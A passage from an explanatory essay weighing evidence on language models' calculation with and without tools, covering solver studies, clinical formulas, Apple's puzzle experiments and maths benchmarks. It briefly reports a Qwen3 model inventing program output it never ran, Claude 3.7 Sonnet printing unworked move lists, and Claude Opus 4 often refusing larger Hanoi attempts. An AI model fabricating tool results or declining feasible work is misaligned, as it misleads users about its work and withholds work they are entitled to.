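| Electronics | voltage across a diode | 16 | 5.098 | 0.353 |
| Chemical engineering | capacity of a surface to hold gas | 12 | 0.457 | 0.387 |
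| Thermodynamics | volume of a gas | 16 | 0.389 | 0.390 |
| Orbital mechanics | angle giving a satellite's position | 16 | 0.301 | 0.273 |
| Heat transfer | temperature of a glowing body | 11 | 0.272 | 0.166 |
| Structural engineering | x in equations of the form xeˣ = k | 13 | 0.223 | 0.128 |
| Fluid mechanics | friction factor of a pipe | 16 | 0.080 | 0.074 |

Electronics accounts for 16 of the 100 problems but more than three-quarters of the total error for direct answers. For the other 84 problems, the table implies a mean error of about 0.28 for direct answers and 0.24 with the solver. The solver therefore reduces error on those problems by about a sixth, compared with almost three-quarters in the headline figures.

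The direct condition was also a narrow test. Kodathala and Vunnam asked models for the answer straight away and did not test models that wrote out their working. They acknowledge that step-by-step prompts might have improved the direct scores. Their results therefore compare a solver only with something close to mental arithmetic.

A normal solver stops when its guesses stop changing, but this one stopped when a guess came within 0.0001 of the true answer, which the program already had and an engineer would not. This probably made little difference if the model's equation was correct, but with a wrong equation the solver could pass close to the right answer by chance, stop there and get full credit.

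The rule also makes the reported solving times hard to interpret. Between 9% and 15% of runs took more than 100 steps, though the method normally needs about ten. Some may have started from a poor guess. Others may have settled on a wrong answer almost immediately and continued to the limit of 1,000 steps because they never reached the true answer. An ordinary solver would have reported those runs as successes.

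Rounding also favoured the solver. Kodathala and Vunnam rounded the true values and the solver's results to three decimal places, but asked for direct answers to three significant figures. One of their examples asks for the friction factor of a water pipe. The equation gives about 0.01947, which rounds to 0.019 at three decimal places. A model that answers 0.0195 is correct to three significant figures but is scored as having a relative error of 2.6%. The effect could be much bigger for the smallest quantities. Some of the gas volumes are around 0.001, and a correct answer of 0.0014 would count as 40% wrong against a rounded value of 0.001.

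The heat transfer problems are also puzzling because they need only a single division, with no iteration. They ask for the temperature of a glowing body, given the wavelength at which it shines most brightly. Dividing 2,898 by that wavelength in micrometres gives the temperature in kelvins. Yet the average error was 27% for direct answers and 17% with the solver. It is hard to believe that these models were so bad at division, so the wording of the questions or the reference answers may be partly responsible.

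### The diode example

The electronics problems are about diodes, components that let current flow easily in only one direction. In the example Kodathala and Vunnam print, a 5-volt source drives current through a 1,000-ohm resistor and a silicon diode. The diode has a saturation current of 10⁻¹⁴ amperes, and the thermal voltage, which depends on temperature, is 0.026 volts. The task is to find the voltage across the diode.

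The voltages across the two components must add up to 5. If V is the voltage across the diode, then

V + 1,000 × 10⁻¹⁴ × (exp(V/0.026) − 1) = 5

A conducting silicon diode usually has about 0.7 volts across it, so 0.7 is a natural first guess. One Newton–Raphson step gives 0.6967 and the next gives 0.6965, after which the first four digits stop changing. The diode voltage is therefore about 0.696 volts. The other 4.304 volts are across the resistor, so the current is 4.304 milliamperes.

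The starting guess affects how long this takes. From 0.5 volts, the first step overshoots to about 4.6 volts, and each later step lowers the estimate by only 0.026 volts, so the solver needs roughly 150 more steps. A model that can estimate a diode's voltage saves the solver a lot of work, but the solver reaches the same answer either way.

Kodathala and Vunnam attribute the huge direct error in electronics to the exponential, which they say magnifies small errors in the voltage. The exponential does turn small voltage errors into large current errors, but here the circuit determines the current and the voltage is the unknown. Even a tenfold error in the current would put the voltage off by only 0.06 volts, so the diode voltage is one of the easiest quantities in the set to guess.

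The ranges given for the electronics problems confirm this. Sources run from 1 to 10 volts, resistors from 100 to 10,000 ohms, and saturation currents from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² amperes. With a thermal voltage of 0.026 volts, every combination gives a diode voltage between about 0.46 and 0.84 volts. Someone who answered 0.7 every time would have a relative error of at most about 0.51, and the reported mean relative error is ten times that.

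The average relative error of 5.1 could come from models giving the wrong quantity. In the printed example, an error of that size means an answer of about 4.25 volts. Giving the resistor's voltage, or the current in milliamperes, would produce 4.304 and a relative error of about 5.2. The match is suggestive, but it comes from one example, and it would be surprising for six models to make this mistake when the question asks for the voltage across the diode in volts. A few very wrong answers could also produce the average. If a model gave one answer 80 times too large and got the other 15 exactly right, its mean error would be about 5.

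Mixed units could cause wild answers. Writing 696, in millivolts, where the scoring program expected 0.696, in volts, gives a relative error of 999. Across 16 problems and six models, one such answer would raise the mean error by more than 10, which is already too much.

Bad reference values seem unlikely to explain the electronics figure, because the solver's results had a mean error of only 0.35 against the same values. The problem was not limited to one model, since even the best had an overall direct error of 0.77, far above the average of 0.28 for the other fields. Finding the cause would require checking the individual questions and answers. Until someone explains the electronics figure, the modest fall from 0.28 to 0.24 is a fairer summary of the study.

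Given a correct equation and a sensible starting guess, the solver should find the answer almost exactly, so most of the remaining 0.24 must come from wrong equations, wrong inputs, failed runs or faulty reference answers. Kodathala and Vunnam attribute the slight decline in thermodynamics to badly written gas equations and unphysical starting guesses. Much of the direct error outside electronics may have had the same causes.

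### How much is arithmetic to blame?

A better way to measure what a calculator adds is to let the model do everything else as usual. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) did this with problems about the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than about five times the speed of sound. The problems come from a graduate textbook, and experienced engineers can solve them without simulation software. The models wrote out their working, and in one version of the test a Python interpreter evaluated each arithmetic expression for them.

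GPT-5.2 got within 1% of the right answer on 52.4% of problems without the calculator and 57.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 33.3% to 38.1%. All four percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 42, so Zheng and colleagues probably ran this comparison on 42 of their 420 problems. In that case, each model gained two correct answers. The test is small, but nothing in it suggests that arithmetic was the main obstacle. Scores for choosing the right formula did not change. A one-page sheet of common formulas helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than the calculator did, raising its result to 40.5%.

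A larger test comes from medicine, where doctors use standard formulas to estimate things such as kidney function from a patient's age, weight and blood tests. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen2.5 models on 1,100 cases covering 55 of these formulas. Each model was given the patient's notes, the correct formula and the correct values for it, then either did the arithmetic itself or wrote a short Python program for an interpreter to run.

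| | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, model does the arithmetic | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| Correct, model writes a program | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Wrong answers, model does the arithmetic | 28.0% | 16.5% |
| Wrong answers, model writes a program | 18.0% | 8.8% |
| No valid answer, model writes a program | 6.7% | 0.7% |

With the program, the larger model gained an estimated 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 14.6). The smaller model gained an estimated 3.3 points, but the interval ran from −3.5 to 10.4, so the program may not have helped it at all.

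However, the smaller model's wrong answers fell by 10 points, partly because some faulty programs gave no valid answer instead of a wrong one. Accuracy doesn't reflect this benefit because it counts both outcomes as failures, but a doctor calculating a dose would much prefer an error message to a wrong answer.

Writing a correct program is a separate skill, and a model that lacks it may do better without the tool. Mistral-7B, another small model, got 39.1% of cases right with its own arithmetic and only 31.4% by writing programs. Phi-3.5-mini, which is even smaller, improved from 53.0% to 57.1% when it wrote programs. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison is still useful because the researchers held the formula, the inputs and the notes constant.

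Removing the formula and the prepared values changed the results far more. The models still had the interpreter, but they now had to recall the formula and find the values in the notes. The larger model's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 44.7%, and the smaller one's from 75.3% to 28.0%. The larger model's drop was more than six times its gain from the interpreter.

Programs written in advance did best where they existed. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues had hand-written code for 22 of the formulas, and with correct inputs it got all 440 matching cases right, compared with 98.6% for programs written by the larger model. The hand-written code did not cover the remaining 660 cases, so the researchers recommend using verified code where it exists, letting the model write a program where it doesn't, and having the system decline to answer when neither is trustworthy.

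### Errors that survive a perfect calculator

A program that runs correctly avoids multiplication errors, lost carries, premature rounding and mistakes in long repetitive procedures, but it may still perform the wrong calculation for the problem.

Choosing the wrong formula accounted for about 18% of the errors that Zheng and colleagues classified, more than any other type. In one problem, GPT-5.2 had to show that certain forces on a vehicle stop depending on its speed once it is going fast enough. The model used a theory that works at moderate supersonic speeds but breaks down at hypersonic ones. Its algebra was competent and its conclusion was correct, so a check of the final answer would have missed the error.

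Cheng and colleagues give an example in which running code hid a sign of an error. A Qwen3 model was counting arrangements, treating those that differ only by a rotation or reflection as the same. The method is to add up some counts and divide by the number of symmetries. The model got 2,420 ÷ 32, or 75.625, which cannot be a number of arrangements. It then wrote a program with the same mistaken assumption, using a form of division that drops any fraction. The program returned 75, and the model gave that as its answer instead of the correct 88.

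Formulas can also go out of date. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues checked the 55 medical formulas against current guidelines and had concerns about 16, including four that newer versions had replaced. On those four, the larger model scored 90.0% by writing programs and 36.5% by doing the arithmetic itself. This was the largest advantage for programs in the study, but it came from accurately reproducing obsolete formulas.

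Wrong inputs can be just as hard to see. If a model enters the diode's saturation current as 10⁻¹² amperes instead of 10⁻¹⁴, the solver returns 0.577 volts, an ordinary value for a diode. In the clinical study, one program used a patient's heart rate where the formula called for the breathing rate. Another error involved a kidney formula that multiplies by body weight, using the patient's actual weight in some versions and an ideal weight based on height in others. The interpreter would calculate either version exactly, but for a 60-year-old man who weighs 100 kilograms, is 170 centimetres tall and has a blood creatinine of 1.0 milligrams per decilitre, the first gives 111 millilitres per minute and the second about 73.

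Units cause trouble because most programs work with bare numbers. If a model writes the diode's thermal voltage as 26, in millivolts, next to a source of 5, in volts, the solver returns 5.00. After Ocampo Osorio and colleagues corrected the formulas, the remaining errors in the programs they sampled were mostly unrequested conversions of correct numbers already in the right units, and values placed one band too high or too low in a scoring table.

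The model also has to call the tool. In 400 runs with Python available, the Qwen3 reasoning models that Cheng and colleagues tested hardly ever did. The engineering and medical studies avoided this problem by sending every calculation to a program, so they show how well tools work when the model doesn't have to decide whether to use them. Even after a successful call, the model can copy the result incorrectly into its answer.

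Training can create the opposite problem. When Cheng and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 model only on examples that used Python and then took the interpreter away, its accuracy fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. In one run, the model kept writing programs, made up their output and reasoned from it. A reader of the working would have seen code followed by what looked like its output, and only the interpreter's records could have shown that nothing had run.

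## The case against trusting a model that cannot calculate unaided

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thinks a model's poor arithmetic is a symptom of a deeper weakness, while supporters of tools treat it as a gap that a program can fill. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, do well on problems that resemble their training data and tend to fail on others. If he is right, a model that makes mistakes in a long calculation may make the same kind of mistakes in work where no calculator can help.

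### Why a machine has no excuse

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people, should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. He would not entrust the world's infrastructure to a system that can't do arithmetic. Defenders of language models often point out that people make the same mistakes as the models. Marcus agrees, and answers that this is why people invented calculators and computers.

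Marcus adds that people often fail at long procedures because they run out of memory, but that this is a poor explanation for the same failure in a program with gigabytes of it. This point is weaker than it looks because most of that memory holds the model's parameters, which don't change while it works. The model keeps track of a calculation mainly through the text it has written so far.

In *Math is hard*, Marcus illustrates the argument with MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, when ChatGPT got about 5%, but its accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. A pocket calculator would have scored 100% throughout. Marcus concludes that MathGLM answered by similarity to its training examples and never learned the procedure for multiplying. The scores are long out of date, but a better score alone wouldn't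 show that a model had learned the procedure.

Marcus has long called for hybrids of neural networks and programs that follow explicit rules, and in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* he counts models' success with code as support for that idea. But he doubts that models use code reliably.

Some evidence for this doubt comes from 2023, when the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 problems with two tools, a code interpreter and the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha. About half the problems needed only elementary maths and access to maps and Wikipedia. Marcus and Davis describe the results in *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think*. GPT-4 was reliable when a problem translated easily into mathematics. It solved some problems that good students would find hard but failed others that many students would find easy.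 Sometimes it did the calculation itself and got it wrong. It also made errors in the commands it sent to Wolfram Alpha, and in a few cases it received the right answer and then misread or rejected it.

GPT-4 is an old model, but the Qwen3 models that rarely called their Python interpreter show that the problem still existed in 2026.

### Apple's four puzzles

Marcus's recent argument centres on an experiment from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave language models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty the researchers could raise one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each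 extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

| Puzzle | Task | Size at which models were failing | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg | 8 disks | 255 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers in a row with one gap | 4 of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 3 pairs | 11 |
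| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | 30 blocks | rises roughly in line with the number of blocks |

The models had no tools and had to write out every move within 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked the moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model at each size. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long written working, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

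On easy puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Written working helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Above a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written working was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. By Marcus's reading of Apple's charts, it got less than 80% of answers right with seven disks and almost none with eight.

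Shojaee and colleagues then gave models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy hardly changed and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Carrying out a method should take less work than discovering one, so they concluded that the models could not reliably follow a sequence of logical steps.

However, the methods were harder to follow than this suggests. The method for the Tower of Hanoi is recursive, meaning it refers back to itself. To move eight disks, the player moves the top seven aside, moves the largest, and puts the seven back on top. Moving seven means first moving six, and so on, so anyone following the method on paper has to keep track of several unfinished moves at once.

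A simpler rule gives the same moves. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Testing models with this rule would distinguish trouble following steps from trouble keeping track of nested instructions.

The instructions for Checker Jumping describe a trial-and-error search in which the model has to undo moves that lead to a dead end, so it still has to do most of the work of solving the puzzle.

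### What caused the collapse?

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, repeated part of the Tower of Hanoi test and reported the results in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its approach at nine disks and above. It wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then printed a wrong list of moves without working it out. Claude Opus 4 often refused to try. This would explain why models wrote less working on the larger puzzles. It may also explain why the instructions made no difference, since the models could already produce the algorithm.

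*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by the model Claude Opus, was the most widely shared reply to Apple. The Decoder reports that it was full of errors. Lawsen later called it a joke, and said in a post quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) that people had mistaken intended satire for serious work. Marcus emphasized that it was a joke, but it could still contain correct calculations, and Shojaee and colleagues responded to several of the same criticisms in a revised version of their paper.

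Lawsen's main objection was that the longer solutions could not fit within the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks need, but not for the 8,191 that 13 need. Apple had tested towers of up to 20 disks, which take over a million moves. The objection is correct for towers above 12 disks, which the revised paper leaves out. But the token limit cannot explain failure with eight disks, whose solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes in the corrected version that the collapse came well before the limit.

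Lawsen suggested that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But a model that stopped early would produce a short list of legal moves, and Apple's simulator found illegal ones, typically around move 40 or 50 in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi.

Lawsen was also right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three people can't carry six or more pairs across under the rules. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and point out that models were already failing at three pairs.

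Another possible explanation is that small errors add up. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy on each move would complete the 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time. An extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which squares the chance of success if the errors are independent. A constant error rate can therefore produce a steep fall in success that looks like a sudden loss of ability.

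The fall in Apple's results was even steeper. If Claude got 75% of answers right with seven disks, a constant error rate per move would give it about 56% with eight, but it got almost none right. Its first mistakes also came too early for a constant error rate. It could often complete the 127 moves for seven disks, but with eight it usually went wrong within about the first 50. In one comparison it made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. The chance of a mistake on each move must have risen with the size of the puzzle. Chan's observation that Claude stopped working out the moves could explain this at nine disks and above, but the failure at eight remains unexplained.

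Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random sampling as a cause by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most probable token. Its accuracy on the eight-disk puzzle was 18.2% with sampling and zero without. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer every time, so 25 attempts at one puzzle amount to little more than one.

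Whatever the cause, anyone who asked these models for a 255-move list would probably have got a wrong one. Apple's results are good evidence against trusting early 2025 models to carry out long, exact procedures in writing, but weaker evidence for the "fundamental" limit on reasoning that Shojaee and colleagues propose.

### The same puzzles with a program

Lawsen asked several models of the same generation to write a program that prints the 32,767 moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing the moves themselves. Lawsen reported very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials to give reliable figures.

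Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, did count. They gave Apple's puzzles to two ordinary models and their reasoning counterparts, with five attempts at each size from 3 to 13. In one version of the test, the model wrote a Python program and an interpreter ran it. At size 13, no model solved any of the four puzzles without tools. With Python, the scores out of five were:

| Puzzle at size 13 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
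|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Checker Jumping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| River Crossing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks World | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Without Python, none of the models solved a Tower of Hanoi with nine or more disks. A scratchpad, which let a model save notes and continue its answer over up to five turns, did not change that. This is evidence against output length as the main cause of these failures.

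Two rows of the table are suspicious. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, but if they did, DeepSeek-R1 solved a River Crossing puzzle that has no solution. Either the boat was larger or the marking program missed illegal moves. The zeros for Checker Jumping are also odd, because they start at three checkers of each colour. That puzzle has only 140 possible arrangements, so a short search program can solve it. A problem with the prompt or the marking seems at least as likely as four models failing to write such a program.

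Blocks World is more informative. DeepSeek-V3 usually failed there even though it had the same interpreter as DeepSeek-R1, so access to a tool was not enough. Khan and colleagues saw a similar contrast with River Crossing when they gave Python to GPT-4o and o4-mini, a reasoning model, and asked each to take 20 pairs across in a boat that holds four. Both began with a faulty plan. GPT-4o ran its plan and returned an invalid solution, while o4-mini tested its plan in a simulation, found the fault and switched to a method that worked. This is only one case, but it fits Marcus and Davis's warning that models can use good tools badly.

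### What later models do

The models Apple tested date from early 2025 or before, and there is little good evidence on how their successors handle the same puzzles. Commenters on Marcus's article reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and that another chatbot had solved it with nine, though only at quiet times of day. Gemini also gave its user code, so it isn't clear that either model worked unaided.

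*BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, includes a case from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With its extended reasoning switched off, the model attempted the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks. It made 22 correct moves and then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is smaller. It made more illegal moves and, at move 63, wrote that all the disks had reached the last peg. The seven-disk puzzle takes at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six disks.

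Better models should solve taller towers, but the arithmetic of the puzzle limits what anyone can learn from this. If slips are equally likely on every move, halving a model's error rate lets it handle just one more disk. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 18.2% of the time with eight disks, which corresponds to an average of about one slip in 150 moves. A model with a tenth of that error rate would have the same success rate with just over 11 disks. Any model that sometimes slips will fail on a tall enough tower, so the fact that it collapses is not very informative. It is more useful to measure how many disks it takes to cause the collapse and whether the model gives any warning.

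### From simple failures to harder work

Marcus asks in *Seven replies* why anyone should expect a model that can't reliably do something as basic as the Tower of Hanoi to get military strategy or molecular biology right. He also argues, in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, that nobody can build reliable agents from models whose answers change when an irrelevant word or two changes.

Scott Alexander answered an earlier form of this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. Alexander argues that people also rely on messy habits of thought that only approximate the tidy abilities Marcus finds missing, so a silly mistake does not show that an ability is absent. Chan gives the example of catching a ball, which people do without solving equations. Chan also admits that they almost certainly could not write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake, and would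 write a script instead.

Marcus can fairly reply that machines should do better than people at this. But that is a standard, whereas he was making a prediction when he asked about molecular biology. A model that fails to meet that standard alone may meet it with a code interpreter. Chan asks why anyone should judge the model by itself when chatbots such as ChatGPT already come with an interpreter.

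Weakness in basic arithmetic often predicts trouble with harder mathematics in people. A student who can't add fractions will probably struggle with calculus, partly because calculus uses fractions and partly because schools teach the subjects in that order. The order of difficulty can be different for models, and some have done advanced mathematics while still making mistakes in long sums.

In tests by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by about the fourth crossing of a three-pair River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. They suspect this is because River Crossing examples are rarer online. Chan disagrees, because solutions to the three-pair puzzle are easy to find, and thinks that choosing among many possible crossings is harder than following a fixed rule.

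But Chan also noticed that models did much better at River Crossing when the prompt used the familiar missionaries and cannibals, or jealous husbands, instead of actors and agents. This supports Marcus's older argument about training data and suggests that engineers should worry more about unusual versions of easy problems than about hard problems from standard textbooks.

Failure at a simple task predicts failure at a harder one when the harder task contains the same operation and the model has to do it unaided. Suppose a model makes a slip in one of every 150 steps. It has only about a 3.5% chance of getting through a 500-step derivation without an error. If a check catches nine slips in ten, the chance rises to about 72%, so the prediction depends on whether anyone checks the steps.

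Poor unaided calculation is a much weaker sign that a model will fail if the model can hand the operation to a program. Shojaee and colleagues ask how a model that can't reliably perform a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. But Song and colleagues found that the same models scored zero out of five on the Tower of Hanoi by hand and five out of five with a program. The models may have remembered that program, since it appears in countless textbooks, and Marcus rightly says that borrowed code is less help with new problems. This objection applies less to the engineering equations that Kodathala and Vunnam used, where the model with the worst direct answers did best when it only had to set up the problem for a solver.

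Some failures matter more because tools do not remove them. In tests by Khan and colleagues, o4-mini, working only in text, repeatedly called River Crossing puzzles impossible when they had known solutions. A model that calls a problem impossible because it failed to solve it could make the same error in chemistry or structural design. With Python, o4-mini detected its own faulty plan, but GPT-4o did not. Whether a model tests its plans probably predicts its performance on harder work better than how many Tower of Hanoi disks it can move.

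Judging a tool's output also takes some unaided ability. An engineer would question an answer of 4.3 volts across a silicon diode, and a model needs to be able to do the same. This is a good reason to want models that can estimate, but checking output doesn't require them to write 255 moves without an error.

Marcus's warning about easy successes may be more useful than his argument from failures. He writes that a model that solves the puzzle with four disks can persuade people that it has a general solution when it does not. Users would have to test a model that works in text at every size they care about, whereas they can read a program once and try it on a few small cases. In Song and colleagues' tests, each model that wrote programs for Blocks World got the same score at every size from 3 to 13.

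## The case for trusting current models without tools

Some models released since Apple's puzzle experiment can solve problems in text that very few people can solve. In July 2026 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5, without tools, on the six problems from that month's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score of 42 points. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved that, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

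Results like this are the main reason to trust a model's unaided work. People usually treat a difficult achievement as evidence of easier skills, so they assume that an olympiad medallist can add fractions. By the same reasoning, a model that can write a correct proof several pages long should be able to do the calculations for a beam. Supporters can also point out that scores on some hard tests barely change without tools, though they should fall sharply if the tools were making up for a serious weakness.

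The evidence comes from reasoning models, so it supports trust in written working and says almost nothing about direct answers.

### Gold medals in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad lasts two days. On each day, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems and write out proofs, using only pen and paper. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days.

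In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model working in ordinary language had scored 35 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the threshold for gold. Both models solved the first five problems but not the sixth.

OpenAI used an unreleased experimental model. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes Alexander Wei, who led the work, as saying that the model had the same time limits as the students and no tools or internet access. OpenAI arranged its own grading by three former IMO medallists.

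Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators officially graded the Google DeepMind model's proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. The model explored several solutions in parallel, and the company gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about IMO questions. Luong and Lockhart describe the approach as based purely on natural language, but do not explicitly rule out a code interpreter. The IMO confirmed that the answers were correct but did not check how the system had produced them.

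The mathematician Terence Tao warned that testing conditions can change a result enormously. He imagined a team leader who gives students several days per problem, or allows calculators and textbooks, or lets all six work together and submits only their best solution. Students who might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these conditions. The 2025 scores were also a poor guide to the models that people could use at the time. xAI's Grok 4, which was already on sale, got 11.9% on the same problems.

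OpenAI's model offered no solution to the sixth problem, and Wei said that it "knew" it did not have a correct one. A model that regularly stopped when it was stuck would be much safer to rely on, but one problem is not enough to show that this model does.

### Olympiads and research questions in 2026

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on new mathematics problems soon after they appear. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), its report on recent results, states that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2025 olympiad, the best model available before the contest scored just under 5%. *Beyond Benchmarks* says that the models grading the 2026 proofs could run code, but not whether GPT-5.5 had tools.

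Tool access is also unclear for the first perfect scores at the 2026 IMO, which the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that July. The Standard's report does not mention tools. Xiaohongshu said it submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading and that nobody could intervene during the test.

Anthropic's result is clearer on this point. Claude Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each problem, with no tools and no surrounding software to guide it, and three other models judged all 24 correct. Two of those judges had graded too generously when MathArena tested them on Claude Opus 4.6's proofs for the USA olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the proofs 66.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave them 58.9%, while the score after human review was 47.0%. However, Anthropic counted a solution as correct only if all three judges agreed. Human experts also gave full marks to one solution per problem,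 which Anthropic had chosen in advance, so the perfect score is probably sound.

Olympiad problems have known solutions and a familiar style. MathArena's ArXivMath test instead takes questions from the summaries of recent research papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts the questions and discards any whose answer someone could guess from earlier work, and a person reviews the rest. Each question has a definite answer, usually a number or formula. GPT-5.5 scored 74.1% without tools on 103 questions from early 2026.

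Later models have done better. On the 49 questions from June 2026, Anthropic reports 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 86.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 66% on both sets, so the June questions don't seem to have been easier.

Anthropic also ran Claude Opus 5 with tools, and its score rose only to 91.3%. Each score is an average over four attempts at 49 questions, or 196 answers, so the model got one more answer right with tools. In MathArena's early trials, letting models run code similarly added less than 5%.

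This is the best evidence that strong models can do without tools, but it depends on the kind of question. One ArXivMath problem asks for the largest fixed step that guarantees an iterative method will converge. The answer is 1/(√3 L), where L is a constant that describes the problem. Finding it takes a long argument but hardly any arithmetic, so a calculator would not help much. A small gain from tools on such questions may only mean that they need little calculation, so it is weaker evidence of how well the model calculates. In the clinical study by Ocampo Osorio and colleagues, where the work was mostly arithmetic, an interpreter raised the larger model's accuracy by 7 points.

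Some of the highest scores are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the models had tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, but does not state next to that score whether it had tools.

### Fifty physics calculations

Physics problems usually end in a number, which makes them a closer match to engineering. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in different branches of theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The researchers made the answers numerical so that a program could grade them and they would be hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for under $3 per problem on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46.

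Both models could write and run their own programs in both versions of the test, so neither version measures unaided calculation. The main version also let them search the web. The second, called the isolated track, did not, and both models scored 46 on it.

Some of the problems would be hopeless without a program. One is to find the width of the patterns that first form in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, and the expected solution is to simulate the fluid in three dimensions. Another leads to differential equations with no exact solution. A program can solve these by guessing the conditions at one end, following the equations to the other end, and adjusting the guess until the values there are right. These results support giving models tools for calculation.

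Chandra and colleagues credit AI agents with solving several important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. They define an agent as a model with access to tools, so these achievements do not show what a model can do without tools.

The isolated track does provide some evidence about memory. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from research papers, and GPT-6 Astra lost only three problems when it could no longer look them up. Zheng and colleagues found that choosing the wrong formula was the most common error on their hypersonic problems, and a calculator cannot fix that. If newer models are much better at recalling and adapting formulas, they have improved at a part of engineering work that tools don't do for them.

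Several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers also seemed wrong at first, but when the experts checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model was right in all of these cases. Other tests have had similar problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found faults in leading physics tests when they re-graded them. MathArena once had 24 candidate problems that the best models could not solve, but had to drop half because the questions or their official answers were flawed.

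So an expert's worked solution isn't always a better guide than a strong model's. But the experts only looked again because the answers disagreed. If a specialist and the model had made the same mistake, the grading program would have marked the answer correct, and probably nobody would have noticed. Some of the specialists had used AI to help write their solutions, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

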